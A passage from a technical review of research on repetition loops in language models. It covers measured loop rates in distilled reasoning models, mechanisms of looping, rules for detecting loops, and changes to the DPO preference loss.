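Pipis and colleagues measured loops in nine open reasoning models on problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students. They sampled 20 answers to each problem at each of six temperatures, with a limit of 30,000 tokens, and counted an answer as looping only if the same long sequence appeared at least 20 times. Most of these models learned to reason by distillation, a form of SFT in which a smaller student model trains on text written by a stronger teacher. This training involves no rejected answers.

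| Model | Loop rate under greedy decoding |
|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen, 7 billion | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen, 32 billion | 37% |
| R1-Distill-Llama, 8 billion | 54% |
| OpenThinker3, 1.5 billion | 30% |
| OpenThinker3, 7 billion | 10% |
| QwQ, 32 billion (teacher of OpenThinker3) | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |

Within each family, smaller models looped more. Every model looped less at higher temperatures, but the small models' answers stayed long, so the added randomness was breaking the loops without making the reasoning more efficient. The differences between small and large models, and between students and teacher, also appeared on 198 difficult science questions.

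Models generally looped more on harder problems. Pipis and colleagues ranked the problems by each model's accuracy at temperature 0.8, then compared how often it looped under greedy decoding. The smaller OpenThinker3 model looped in 51% of its answers to the hardest problems and 13% of those to the easiest.

The Phi-4 models, by contrast, looped more on easy problems. They often found the answer, presented it, and then endlessly repeated sentences such as "We'll produce answer in plain text," and they reached an answer more often when the problem was easy. This looks very much like the tail repetition Meta observed, but it was already common in Phi-4-reasoning, a distilled model. A model that repeats the end of its answer may therefore have learned to do so before any training with a pairwise loss.

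The last two rows of the table compare Phi-4-reasoning with Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which is the same model after a small amount of reinforcement learning. The two loop about equally often. Reinforcement learning had larger effects in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), where one form lowered the loop rate of Qwen3-8B from 56.8% to 48.1% and another, which scored each reasoning step separately, lowered it to 26.5%. However, the paper's loop detector also flagged repeated step headings and frequent self-correction. Before this training, 25.9% of the flagged answers were correct, compared with 16.1% of the rest, so many of the flagged answers were probably not stuck in loops.

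### Errors in learning

A student model that copied its teacher perfectly would loop no more often than the teacher. OpenThinker3 has a looping rate of 30%, compared with 4% for its teacher, QwQ. Pipis and colleagues conclude that this difference comes from errors in learning, where the student's probabilities differ from those in the training data. They identify two ways such errors cause loops.

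One begins when a useful step is hard to learn and an unhelpful one is easy. In a difficult proof, the correct next step depends on the details of the problem, but restating a known fact is possible almost anywhere. Proposition 3.1 considers $n$ equally common situations, each with its own correct step. The training data takes the correct step with probability $1-p$ and an easy step, the same in every situation, with probability $p$. If the student cannot tell the situations apart, it must use the same probabilities in all of them. Let $q_0$ be its probability for the easy step and $q_i$ its probability for the correct step of situation $i$. Its average loss is

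$$\ell = -p\log q_0 - \frac{1-p}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log q_i$$

The loss is lowest when each probability equals the coefficient in front of its logarithm, which gives

$$q_0 = p, \qquad q_i = \frac{1-p}{n}$$

Suppose the teacher makes progress 70% of the time and takes the easy step of restating a fact 30% of the time. Under greedy decoding, the teacher always makes progress. A student that confuses five situations, each with a different correct step, splits the 70% among those steps and gives each a probability of 0.14. The restatement is the same in all five situations, so it keeps its probability of 0.30, and greedy decoding picks it. If the restatement leads back to the same point, the student will make the same choice again and loop, even though most steps in its training data made progress.

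Pipis and colleagues tested this with a puzzle in which a model must find its way through a star-shaped network. Several paths lead outward from a central root, and the goal lies at the end of one. Only the choice at the root is difficult, because the model must look ahead to see which path leads to the goal. They trained an 85-million-parameter transformer from scratch on two million random walks that moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3.

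With five long paths, the model tended to go back and forth between the start and the root. Under greedy decoding it reached the goal 5.5% of the time, compared with 20% for picking a path at random. With five shorter paths, the model learned which path to take at the root, and greedy decoding produced no loops. In a version where the training walks also explored wrong paths, a temperature of 1 greatly reduced looping, but the model still needed 67 steps on average, compared with 25 for a perfect learner, and reached the goal 72% of the time.

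DPO could make the problem worse, although this account does not involve a pairwise loss. Suppose the student gives the easy step a probability of 0.30 and each of five possible steps forward 0.14, and the rejected answer takes one of the five that is wrong. In the simplified model behind the squeezing effect, a downward push of size 1 on that wrong step raises the easy step from 0.30 to 0.37 and each of the other steps forward only from 0.14 to 0.145. Most of the probability lost by the wrong step therefore goes to the easy step, which restates the fact. If the chosen answer takes a different step from the same point, its upward push cancels this effect. Nobody has tested whether the effect occurs in real reasoning models.

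Pipis and colleagues' other mechanism can cause loops even when no step is difficult. In a second version of the puzzle, the training walks picked a path at random each time they reached the root, followed it to the end, and went back to the start if it was wrong. The model learned these probabilities almost correctly, giving each of the five paths roughly 0.2. However, its small errors tended to favour the same path each time, and greedy decoding always picks the most probable option, even when its lead is tiny. With greedy decoding, the most visited path in each run received almost 12 visits on average, and the model reached the goal only 44% of the time. At the positive temperatures they tested, it succeeded about 99% of the time.

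Self-reinforcement alone does not explain this. The model's top choice stayed the same between consecutive visits to the root in 80% of cases, which could be because it had just made that choice. But its second choice also stayed the same in 60% of cases, even though greedy decoding never selects it. Greedy looping disappeared when Pipis and colleagues changed the training walks to slightly favour paths not yet tried.

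Both mechanisms have counterparts in real reasoning. When OpenThinker3-1.5B got stuck on the problem about two-letter words, Pipis and colleagues cut its answer just before the final loop and had both it and its teacher, QwQ-32B, continue from there with greedy decoding. The student looped in all five attempts and the teacher in none. They then sampled 50 continuations from each model at temperature 0.7. A third model judged that 34 of the teacher's continuations contained a key insight, compared with one of the student's.

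On another problem, the student first kept returning to one wrong equation, then got stuck on a list of sums. When the teacher took over at the list, it also looped in all five greedy attempts. A model that rarely starts looping on its own can thus have trouble leaving a loop already in its context.

Even a very small amount of repetitive training data may make loops hard to leave. In the puzzle, Pipis and colleagues replaced one training walk in a thousand with a walk that only went back and forth between the start and the root. The model behaved almost normally at first, but once it had gone back and forth a few times, the probability of doing so again climbed towards 1. Without these examples, that probability stayed level or fell. Adding them raised the average number of returns to the start from 6 to 34 at a temperature of 0.2. The experiment used ordinary next-token training and did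 not test the effect of a few repetitive answers on the chosen side of preference pairs.

### Loops over digits and loops over sentences

*Circular Reasoning* tested a wider range of models, including base models. Its benchmark, LoopBench, has 700 tasks designed to induce loops, such as calculating a square root to hundreds of digits or solving the Tower of Hanoi move by move. The researchers distinguish numerical loops, in which digits repeat, from statement loops, in which sentences repeat. The open models ran at a temperature of 0.6 with a mild penalty on repeated tokens, so their loop rates are not comparable with those measured under greedy decoding.

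| Model | Numerical loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 17.1% | 44.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen, 14 billion | 19.1% | 37.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen, 32 billion | 14.0% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-8B-base | 20.6% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.0% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.4% | 4.3% |
| Gemma-2-27B (base) | 13.5% | 2.1% |
| Gemma-2-27B-it (instruction-tuned) | 25.0% | 0.0% |

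*Circular Reasoning* reports no significant relation between a model's tendency to loop and either its size or whether it was distilled. This seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues, but the result combines two kinds of loop that change differently with size. Statement loops become less common as models grow in both the distilled Qwen family and Qwen3, which agrees with Pipis and colleagues' results on contest problems. Numerical loops show no such decline, and in Qwen3 they increase with size. Distillation does not always lead to frequent loops. A version of Qwen3-8B distilled from a later DeepSeek model looped on 15.4% of the tasks, compared with 29.3% for Qwen3-8B itself.

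The overall loop rate was 15.6% for the base Gemma model and 25.0% for the released, instruction-tuned version. All of the increase was in numerical loops, and statement loops disappeared. The increase is not clear evidence that post-training did harm, because the instruction-tuned model may have followed the prompt's instruction to write every intermediate step, producing longer strings of digits in which it could get stuck. Its post-training also included more than one stage, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of preference fine-tuning. The two Phi-4 reasoning models allow a closer comparison. They looped at nearly the same rate on LoopBench, 41.2% before the additional reinforcement learning and 41.9% after. This agrees with Pipis and colleagues' finding, despite different tasks and detectors.

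Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a later member of the Llama 3 family, looped on 20.8% of LoopBench tasks but never on the AIME problems or a set of 200 graduate-level questions. Commercial models also looped on LoopBench. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rates, at 4.7% and 5.3% with their reasoning modes on. Both are 2025 models that have since been replaced by stronger ones. The newer open Gemma 4 models with 26 and 31 billion parameters also looped when Lazaridis and colleagues gave them three prompts known to cause loops, and they did not escape the loops when the limit was doubled from 4,000 to 8,000 tokens.

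Before a model gets stuck repeating sentences (a statement loop), it usually returns to similar points in different words. *Circular Reasoning* grouped the model's sentences by their internal representations and found that the model often came back to the same few groups before it repeated any text exactly. Words such as "But" and "Wait", which often introduce a new attempt, became unusually frequent just before the loop and drew more of the model's attention. Monitoring the internal representations predicted between 64% and 76% of statement loops, typically 40 or 50 sentences ahead, but also raised false alarms in 24% to 34% of normal answers.

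Because models repeat ideas before they repeat exact text, loop rates depend heavily on what counts as a loop. *Circular Reasoning* found loops in 3.3% of Qwen3-8B's answers to the 2025 AIME problems, while the looser detector in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* found them in 56.8%. Decoding settings and prompts may explain part of this difference but are unlikely to explain all of it.

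Running out of tokens is an equally imperfect sign of a loop. In *Speculative Acceptance Does Not Decay with Position* (2026), a distilled R1 model came close to or reached its limit of 16,384 tokens on 46 of 500 problems under greedy decoding and 16 with sampling. In most of the 46 answers, the model kept rechecking the same reasoning in new words, and only five contained much verbatim repetition near the end. Self-reinforcement of exact text would therefore explain few of the 46, though all of them would be useless to a user.

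### Pruned models

Making a model smaller after training can also cause loops. Lee and colleagues pruned a Llama model by removing either whole layers or parts within layers, then fine-tuned the pruned models on the Alpaca instruction data. They gave each model the first 50 tokens of Wikipedia passages and had it generate 200 more.

| Model | Greedy decoding | Nucleus sampling, threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
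| Unpruned | 26.6% | 5.9% |
| Parts within layers removed | 63.1% | 12.4% |
| Whole layers removed | 63.7% | 15.4% |

The comparison combines pruning with fine-tuning, but the fine-tuning data probably did not cause the repetition. Li and colleagues found that training Llama 2 on Alpaca greatly reduced repetition, so pruning probably increased it more than these figures indicate. Pruned models can score almost as well as unpruned ones on standard tests, so a developer could release one without noticing the problem.

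Lee and colleagues attribute the loops to two changes in the model's probabilities. First, a pruned model gives more probability to tokens that were very unlikely under the original, and picking one of them can lead into a loop. Second, where the original gave several continuations about equal probability, the pruned model may give one much more than the others, which leaves less probability for tokens that would break a loop once it has begun. Squeezing by a pairwise loss would have the same effect on the alternatives, so their low probability in a finished model isn't enough to identify which process caused it.

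### Tracing a loop to preference fine-tuning

Loop rates from before and after a training stage set a lower limit on the share of later loops that are new. If a model looped on 10% of prompts before the stage and 25% after it, at most 10 of those 25 percentage points can come from prompts that already caused loops. At least 15 of the 25 points, or 60% of the later loops, are therefore new. The table applies this calculation to the comparisons above.

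| Comparison | Before | After | Later loops that must be new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing text, SFT to DPO | 0.8% | 4.6% | at least 83% |
| Phi-4 reasoning models on AIME, further reinforcement learning | 43% | 45% | at least 4% |
| Gemma-2-27B on LoopBench, base to instruction-tuned | 15.6% | 25.0% | at least 38% |
| Llama, pruning of parts within layers and SFT, greedy | 26.6% | 63.1% | at least 58% |

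Only the top row isolates the effect of DPO, and it covers repetition in short outputs on a specialised task. When a preference-tuned reasoning model loops on a contest problem under greedy decoding, the best starting assumption is that the looping began before preference tuning. Distilled models loop this way in 10% to 76% of their answers, even though their distillation data contains no rejected answers.

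Failure on an ordinary question at normal sampling settings is much stronger evidence of a problem in recent training. In *Circular Reasoning*, most of the open models looped on fewer than 3% of the graduate-level questions at a temperature of 0.6. The model that BramVanroy described broke down after one or two tokens, too early for circling or a difficult step in the reasoning to have caused it. Such a failure soon after DPO is good reason to suspect that run, but the cause could just as easily be the learning rate, the data or a formatting error as the DPO loss.

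An unchanged loop rate does not rule out an effect from preference fine-tuning either. Gemma's instruction tuning removed one kind of loop but added another, and on a different mix of tasks the two changes could have cancelled out in the overall rate. DPO could similarly teach a model to stop reliably after short answers but make it more likely to loop in long ones.

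## Measuring loops and tracing them to a training stage

Most loop detectors search the finished text for repeated strings, but they differ in how long a string must be and how often it must recur to count as a loop. Two detectors can therefore give very different loop rates for the same outputs, and different estimates of how much a training stage changed that rate.

### Rules for detecting loops in text

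Pipis and colleagues count an answer as looping if any sequence of 30 tokens occurs in it at least 20 times. Their reasoning models could write 30,000 tokens, enough for a stuck model to repeat a sequence hundreds of times. A model that isn't stuck might still restate an equation a few times in an answer that long, and the high threshold avoids counting this as a loop.

Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* (2026) uses a much lower threshold. Its detector looks for a section of text that repeats at least four times, over at least 60 characters.

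Lee and colleagues measure how much of an output one short pattern fills. Their coverage-based repetition rate, CREP, is the percentage of outputs in which a single pattern fills at least 30% of the text:

$$\mathrm{Coverage}(s) = \max_r \frac{N\,n_r(s)}{T}, \qquad \mathrm{CREP} = \frac{100}{|D|}\sum_{s\in D}\mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{Coverage}(s)\ge 0.3\big]$$

Here $n_r(s)$ is the number of times the $N$-token pattern $r$ occurs in a $T$-token output $s$. $D$ is the set of outputs, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Lee and colleagues try every pattern length from 4 to 16 tokens.

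Kutalev and Markoff (2024), in *Investigating on RLHF methodology*, measure repeated strings in characters instead of tokens. They say an answer contains a repetition if a string of more than 20 characters occurs at least seven times, or if a string of more than 100 characters occurs at least twice in a row. It contains a cycle if the model keeps repeating text until it runs out of context.

One of the pruned models that Lee and colleagues tested kept writing "The cemetery is designed to be a peaceful place." The sentence is about ten tokens and 48 characters long. Suppose a 200-token output contains it eight times in a row, followed by other text.

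| Rule | What it finds | Loop? |
|---|---|---|
| Pipis and colleagues | The same 30 tokens occur 6 times | No |
| CREP | The sentence fills 80 of 200 tokens, or 40% | Yes |
| Liquid AI | Eight repeats over about 390 characters | Yes |
| Kutalev and Markoff, repetition | A 48-character string occurs 8 times | Yes |
| Kutalev and Markoff, cycle | The repeats stop before the limit | No |

The 30-token rule would flag this sentence only after the model had written it 22 times in a row, which takes 220 tokens. Lee and colleagues let their models write only 100 or 200 tokens, so the rule would have missed every loop of this kind in their data. CREP can instead miss loops in long answers. If a reasoning model writes sensibly for 22,000 tokens and then repeats the cemetery sentence until it reaches a limit of 30,000, the sentence fills only 27% of the answer, so CREP would not flag the answer.

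Implementing CREP from the formula alone also inflates its values, because overlapping matches count the same tokens more than once. In the cemetery example, a 16-token pattern would appear to cover 56% of the text. Lee and colleagues' published algorithm avoids most of this inflation by first finding the length of the repeating unit.

The measured rate of looping can depend heavily on the rule used to detect it. Kutalev and Markoff tested a 7-billion-parameter SFT model on prompts that tended to make their models repeat themselves, and found repetitions in 11.7% of its answers but cycles in only 2.19%. After they ran DPO with repetitive answers as the rejected ones, repetitions fell by 70% and cycles by 81%, so the choice of rule also affected how much the training appeared to help.

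A loop rate depends on the detector, the prompts, the length limit and the decoding settings, and some groups choose prompts because they cause loops. Loop rates from different papers therefore can't be compared directly. A change within one paper, measured the same way throughout, is much more informative than a difference between papers.

### What repeated strings miss

Exact matching fails when the text changes slightly each time, as in the numbered list of constellations that got stuck on Volans. *Demystifying OPD* (2026), which studies distillation in which the student trains on its own outputs, uses compression instead. Its repetition rate is the share of long outputs whose endings a compression program can shrink drastically. This measure would probably catch the Volans list, because compression also shrinks text that nearly repeats.

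The same work separately reports the truncation rate, the share of outputs that hit the length limit. *One Byte, One Token* combines truncation and repetition, labeling an answer bad if it reaches the limit, if at least 10% of its eight-token sequences are repeats, or if it repeats whole sentences at least twice. A combined rule misses fewer loops but also counts answers that are long but not repetitive.

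Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, found failures that standard repetition counts missed. They trained 17 pretrained models with a loss that ranks answers by their average log-probability per token. After training, a standard count flagged none of the samples from Gemma-2-9B, yet 11 of the 12 samples they had saved cycled through forms of the word "crash". In other runs the failure began only after the visible answer ended, so a test with a tight length limit stopped too early to detect it. Some models produced strings of unrelated words, which contain no repeats. To catch these, Li and colleagues also measured how probable the samples were under the original model.

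### Probabilities as warning signs

Text detectors find a loop only after the model has written it. Developers can also track the model's probabilities during training. The most familiar of these is the log-probability of the chosen answers. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) tested what this log-probability predicts. They trained two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using DPO and two other pairwise losses. At intervals, a reward model compared the trained model's answers to 433 prompts with those of other models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo.

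The best answers often came from models that gave the chosen answers a middling log-probability. A higher log-probability was associated with better recall of facts, but not reliably with better answers overall. Log-probability also had no clear relation to output length. The models could write up to 2,048 tokens, so if a low log-probability had led to frequent loops, the average output should have been longer. This indirect evidence suggests that likelihood displacement is a poor warning sign of loops.

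Results from two models in Li and colleagues' experiments support that conclusion. In Gemma-2-9B, the chosen answers became slightly more probable during the training that left the model cycling through forms of "crash". In Llama-3.2-3B, the log-probability of the rejected answers fell by more than 30 units per token, a very large drop, but the model's samples stayed almost as fluent as before.

Shi and colleagues looked for signs of over-optimisation, in which the measure being optimised keeps improving while the outputs get worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) had already found this pattern under three pairwise losses, in models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. Shi and colleagues proposed two indicators based on the probabilities of the model's ten most likely next tokens. One is the sum of these probabilities. The other is their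 entropy, which is high when they are nearly equal and low when one dominates.

Under DPO and IPO, entropy rose and then fell, often turning at about the same time as the quality of the answers. Under the third loss, a hinge loss, entropy kept rising while the total probability of the ten tokens shrank, so the model increasingly picked tokens from outside them. Falling entropy is the more plausible warning of loops, because it means that probability is concentrating on a few tokens. But Shi and colleagues checked both indicators against the reward model's judgments, not against repetition.

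The log-likelihood of the greedy choice has even less support as a warning sign. It rose sharply in Ren and Sutherland's DPO runs, but they did not compare it with a loop rate. A related measurement by Li and colleagues suggests that such a rise can be harmless. In 17 runs with Llama-2, they tracked where probability moved when training lowered it for tokens in the rejected answers. In the DPO runs, which did not collapse, 77% to 80% of it moved to tokens that had been among the original model's ten most likely. In most of the runs that collapsed into repetition, the figure was 5% or less. Across all 17 runs, a higher share correlated with better scores from two reward models.

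### A shift shared by every context

The repeated tokens in these collapsed runs were usually ones that the original model had considered extremely unlikely, so squeezing cannot explain them. Li and colleagues traced them to a change in the hidden embeddings. At each position $t$ in a rejected answer of $T$ tokens, they subtracted the original model's embedding from the trained model's and averaged the differences:

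$$\bar{b} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(h_t - h_t^{\mathrm{base}}\big)$$

They then averaged the result over many answers to get a vector $\bar{b}$, which they call the common-mode offset. This offset was nearly the same across prompts and positions and similar for chosen and rejected answers, so it changes both answers' scores by similar amounts and has little effect on the pairwise loss. In four collapsing runs, it lowered both scores by 15 to 65 units per token but changed the gap between them by less than 3.

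The offset raises the same tokens' logits in every context, much as training does in the bag-of-words model. Li and colleagues compare $g_t$, the advantage the offset gives a token, with $m_t$, the lead that the original model's top choice had over that token. When the ratio $g_t/m_t$ exceeds 1, the offset alone is enough to make the token the new top choice. If this happens at most positions, the model can repeat the token endlessly.

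Unlike the other signals, this one has passed causal tests. When Li and colleagues added the offset to an untrained copy of the model, the copy began repeating the same token, but random vectors of equal length did not cause this. When they subtracted half of the offset's effect on the logits from a collapsed Llama-2 model, the share of degenerate greedy outputs fell from 100% to 0% on 60 prompts.

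The offset can also give early warning of a collapse. In 510 snapshots from ten models that collapsed and three healthy runs, no token took over most positions while its median ratio was below 1. In seven of nine models that Li and colleagues followed closely, the token that eventually took over was already among the eight that the offset raised most, up to 1,200 training steps earlier. They found this after the runs had finished, and nobody has yet used it to stop a run before it collapsed. The ratio can also rise above 1 without a collapse, as in Llama-3.2-3B, where it reached 2.75.

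### Planted loops and the end token

The offset describes a collapse onto one token or word. To study repetition of whole sentences, Lee and colleagues inserted loops into 1,000 contexts from Wikipedia and measured the model's probability of continuing the repetition. They counted the probability of every other token as escape mass, including tokens that nucleus sampling would discard, so the real chance of escape could be lower than their figures.

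One experiment compared three ways of retraining a pruned Llama model. With ordinary distillation from the unpruned model, the probability of continuing a planted loop rose quickly to a high level. It rose more slowly when distillation gave more weight to tokens the unpruned model was confident about, and was lower still with added training on pairs that contrast a loop with a normal continuation. Loop rates in ordinary text, measured by CREP, followed the same order, at 7.3%, 1.7% and 0.6%. Escape mass in planted loops therefore predicted the ranking of these three models, but three versions of one model are a small sample, and the experiment did not compare SFT with ordinary DPO.

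The probability of the end token is more relevant to loops that begin where an answer should end. In the dialogue models that Lai and colleagues trained, this probability was low after both DPO and OTPO, a variant that weights tokens by how well they match between the two answers in a preference pair. About 10% of replies from both models ran to 30 tokens or more, compared with 2% after SFT, and both models repeated themselves more than the SFT model. TD-DPO, the variant Lai and colleagues developed, kept the probability close to its SFT level and had the lowest repetition rate, at 0.33%.

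A low end-token probability identified the losses that produced long and repetitive replies in this one setting. This measure can't detect a loop that begins in the middle of an answer. It also doesn't show whether failing to stop caused the repetition, since training could have affected both separately.

### Designing a test of cause

The basic test compares the SFT checkpoint with the preference-tuned checkpoint trained from it, using the same prompts, chat format, decoding settings and length limit. Researchers should compare the answers prompt by prompt to see which prompts began to cause loops and which stopped. They should report results for ordinary prompts separately from results for prompts known to cause loops.

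The comparison should cover several temperatures, including zero, because squeezing alone should add loops under sampling but not under greedy decoding.

Measuring a loop rate also requires many answers. *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* used 25 to 30 test cases for each problem. If a model loops on none of 30 prompts, its true loop rate could still be about 10%. Reliably telling a 1% rate from a 2% rate would take roughly 2,300 answers from each checkpoint.

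A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the downward push on rejected answers from the effect of extra training. One control is to give the SFT model the same amount of extra SFT on only the chosen answers. Another is to repeat the preference stage with a weaker downward push, for example at half and a quarter of its original strength. If the push causes the loops, they should become rarer as it weakens.

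These runs must also involve comparable amounts of training. When Li and colleagues trained all of Llama-2's parameters, the collapse came once the sum of the learning rates over all steps reached a certain value. From two earlier runs, they predicted that a third would collapse between steps 200 and 300, and it did at step 250. A run with a weaker push might therefore look safe only because it stopped too soon.

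Another check would be to train with the labels reversed, so that the rejected answer becomes the chosen one. If models trained on ordinary helpfulness pairs looped whichever answer was chosen, that would suggest the loops come from the contrast between the answers rather than from what people preferred. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) uses pairs that contrast a repetitive answer with a repaired version of it. One preference dataset marks the repetitive answer as chosen, and another is meant to reduce repetition. SFT datasets made from the repetitive and the repaired answers allow a comparison with training that has no rejected answers.

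### Which parts researchers have completed

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* compares repetition before and after DPO and uses additional SFT as a control, but only for short reconstructions of text. Repetition rose after DPO but not after the additional SFT.

Lai and colleagues' method, TD-DPO, changes only how training lowers the probability of the rejected answer. The best setting doubled the weight of tokens that differed from the chosen answer and halved the weight of tokens the two answers shared. This cut repetition to less than a tenth of the rate under DPO. Since TD-DPO penalized the differing tokens more than DPO did, the harm probably came from lowering the probability of words that also belonged in good replies. If the end token counted as shared, its lower weight would also help explain why the model still ended its replies properly.

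Li and colleagues varied how hard training pushes the two answers apart over a wider range, by using different losses on the same UltraFeedback pairs. For each loss, they estimated the per-token gap between the answers at which the push has almost stopped. This gap is about $5/\beta$ for a loss that averages log-probabilities over the answer. DPO sums them, so its gap is about $5/(\beta|y|)$ for an answer of $|y|$ tokens. The table gives the share of sampled outputs that were repetitive or nearly empty. All runs started from pretrained Llama-2-7B unless marked otherwise.

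| Loss | Gap per token at which the push fades | Normal training | Three times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking, with a reference model | 42 | 99% | 99% |
| SimPO | 2.4 | 0.7% | 80% |
| SimPO, Llama-3.1-8B | 2.4 | 30% | 86% |
| SimPO, Llama-3-8B after SFT | 3.0 | 1.3% | 0% |
| DPO | 0.3 | 3% | 1% |

DPO probably avoids collapse because its push fades much sooner than that of the per-token loss. The reference model does not explain the difference, since the per-token loss also included one and still led to collapse. In a separate control, Li and colleagues trained Llama-2 only on the chosen answers from a driving dataset. This also produced a shared offset, but no token dominated, whereas adding the ranking loss on that dataset led to collapse. These runs show that a contrast between answers can cause severe repetition when the loss keeps pushing for long enough, and that DPO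 at its usual setting did not cause it.

The SimPO run that began after SFT also avoided repetition, but longer training still made its answers worse. Two reward models preferred its answers to the SFT model's on about 64% of prompts after normal training, but on 33% after three times as much training. This run used different settings from the other SimPO runs, so those settings, rather than SFT, may have prevented the collapse. When Li and colleagues transferred the offset from the collapsed Llama-3.1 run to the SFT model, its median ratio was still above 1, which suggests that SFT would only delay the problem.

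The DPO runs started from a pretrained model, whereas in practice DPO most often starts from an SFT checkpoint. The samples for the reward-model comparison were at most 256 tokens long, too short to reveal the loops that reasoning models fall into after thousands of tokens. Pipis and colleagues tested long answers at six temperatures, but they used released models, without a matched pair of checkpoints from before and after DPO. None of these groups compared matched SFT and DPO checkpoints on long answers at a range of temperatures.

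## Trials of changes to the preference loss and its data

Most proposed changes to preference fine-tuning aim to keep the chosen answer from losing probability or to weaken the squeezing effect. Researchers usually judge them by the chosen answer's probability or by win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge, normally another language model, prefers the new model's answer. Neither measure counts loops, so most claims that these changes would reduce loops are fairly weak inferences. For example, a chosen answer with a log-probability of −40 has a probability of about $4\times10^{-18}$, so a loss that holds it there still leaves almost all of the model's probability free to move to other text, including repeated phrases.

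Two groups counted repetition when they changed the loss. Lai and colleagues' dialogue models repeated themselves far less after training with TD-DPO or SimPO than with DPO. In Li and colleagues' runs, a per-token ranking loss caused collapses into repetition that did not occur with DPO.

### A likelihood term and masked tokens

The simplest change adds the SFT loss on the chosen answer to the DPO loss:

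$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big]$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the strength of this likelihood term. Two states of training can have the same DPO loss of 0.201 even though the chosen answer's log-probability has risen from −40 to −35 in the first and fallen from −40 to −45 in the second. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the total loss is 7.2 in the first state and 9.2 in the second, so training now favours the first.

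Some versions divide the log-probability by the answer's length, which makes the term much weaker. For a 100-token answer, a coefficient of 0.2 pushes the chosen answer up with a strength of only 0.002. DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ starts with a push of 0.05 on each answer, which falls to 0.002 only after the log-probability gap between the answers has grown by about 39. The divided term therefore has little effect at first and matters mostly after DPO's push has weakened.

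Meta used a coefficient of 0.2 for this term when it trained Llama 3. Ant Group's Ling Team (2025), in *Every FLOP Counts*, used 0.05 in the second of two DPO phases for its Ling models, to stop good answers from losing probability. The team did not compare training with and without the term, and did not report loop rates.

If the term covers the end-of-text token, it also trains the model directly to stop after a good answer, which could prevent loops that begin where the answer should have ended. It helps much less once the model is already repeating itself, because chosen answers rarely contain long repetitions.

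Developers can also mask some tokens, which means leaving them out of the DPO loss. Meta masked the header and end tokens in response to repetition, and this is the only change covered here that a developer adopted for that reason. With the end token masked, DPO no longer directly trains the model when to stop, so a model that learned to stop badly during SFT will probably still do so.

The Ling Team did nearly the reverse in an extra DPO stage meant to fix formatting. Each pair contained the same reasoning in two formats, and the team masked everything except the formatting. Without the mask, DPO would also have lowered the probability of the valid reasoning in the rejected answer. Scores rose on all seven benchmarks, with the largest gain on a set of Chinese university entrance questions, from 57.1 to 63.7. However, the team did not run the stage without the mask.

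Both masks remove material that the two answers share. The best evidence that this can help is the low repetition rate under TD-DPO, which gives shared tokens less weight. However, TD-DPO also gives the other tokens more weight, so its result does not isolate the effect of reducing the weight on shared tokens.

### Weakening the push against the rejected answer

DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds a penalty that applies only when the chosen answer is less likely than it was under the reference model. The penalty is $\lambda$ times the fall in the chosen answer's log-probability, and it is subtracted from the gap between the chosen and rejected answers in the DPO loss. Suppose the chosen answer's log-probability has fallen by 5 and the rejected answer's by 20, so the gap is 15. With $\lambda = 5$, the penalty is 25, the adjusted gap is −10, and the loss rises from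 0.20 to 1.31. Training can then reduce the loss fastest by making the chosen answer more likely again.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, instead scale down the rejected answer's part of the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Shift}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(s(y_w) - f\,s(y_l))\big)\Big]$$

Here $s(y)$ is the change in an answer's log-probability since the start of training, and $f$ is a number slightly below 1. Yang and colleagues prove that after one training step, the chosen answer's log-probability differs from its value under DPO by $(1-f)$ times a quantity that measures how much updates on the two answers overlap. On a Llama 3 model after SFT, this quantity was positive for 71% of pairs. The drawback is that the gap between the two answers is smaller than under DPO.

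The formula also changes how the loss responds when both answers become less likely. If both log-probabilities drop by 100, the DPO loss stays the same. With $f = 0.95$, the expression $s(y_w) - f\,s(y_l)$ drops by 5, so the loss rises. With $f = 1.05$, the expression grows by 5, so training can keep reducing the loss by making both answers less likely.

Yang and colleagues tried $f = 1.05$, a 5% change in the wrong direction, with Llama 3-8B. The model soon produced unreadable text, though they do not say whether it was repetitive. They blame the similarity of the two answers in most pairs, but the arithmetic suggests that the loss itself would encourage a collapse.

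DPO-Shift should strongly resist the repetitive collapses that Li and colleagues studied, in which both answers lost probability together. If two 100-token answers each lost 15 units of log-probability per token, the loss would rise from 0.69 to about 7.5 with $\beta = 0.1$ and $f = 0.95$. Yang and colleagues did not test this, and plain DPO already avoided such collapses.

Their results show only a loose link between the chosen answer's probability and the quality of the output. With $f = 0.95$, perplexity on chosen answers from the test set was 4.5, compared with 19.0 for DPO, which means the typical probability of a token in those answers was 0.22 instead of 0.05. Yet on MT-Bench, where GPT-4o scores conversations from 1 to 10, the same setting scored 6.44 with Llama 3-8B and 6.88 with Qwen 2-7B, while DPO scored 6.51 and 6.88. Other values of $f$ did somewhat better with Llama, up to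 6.74, but no fixed value beat DPO with Qwen.

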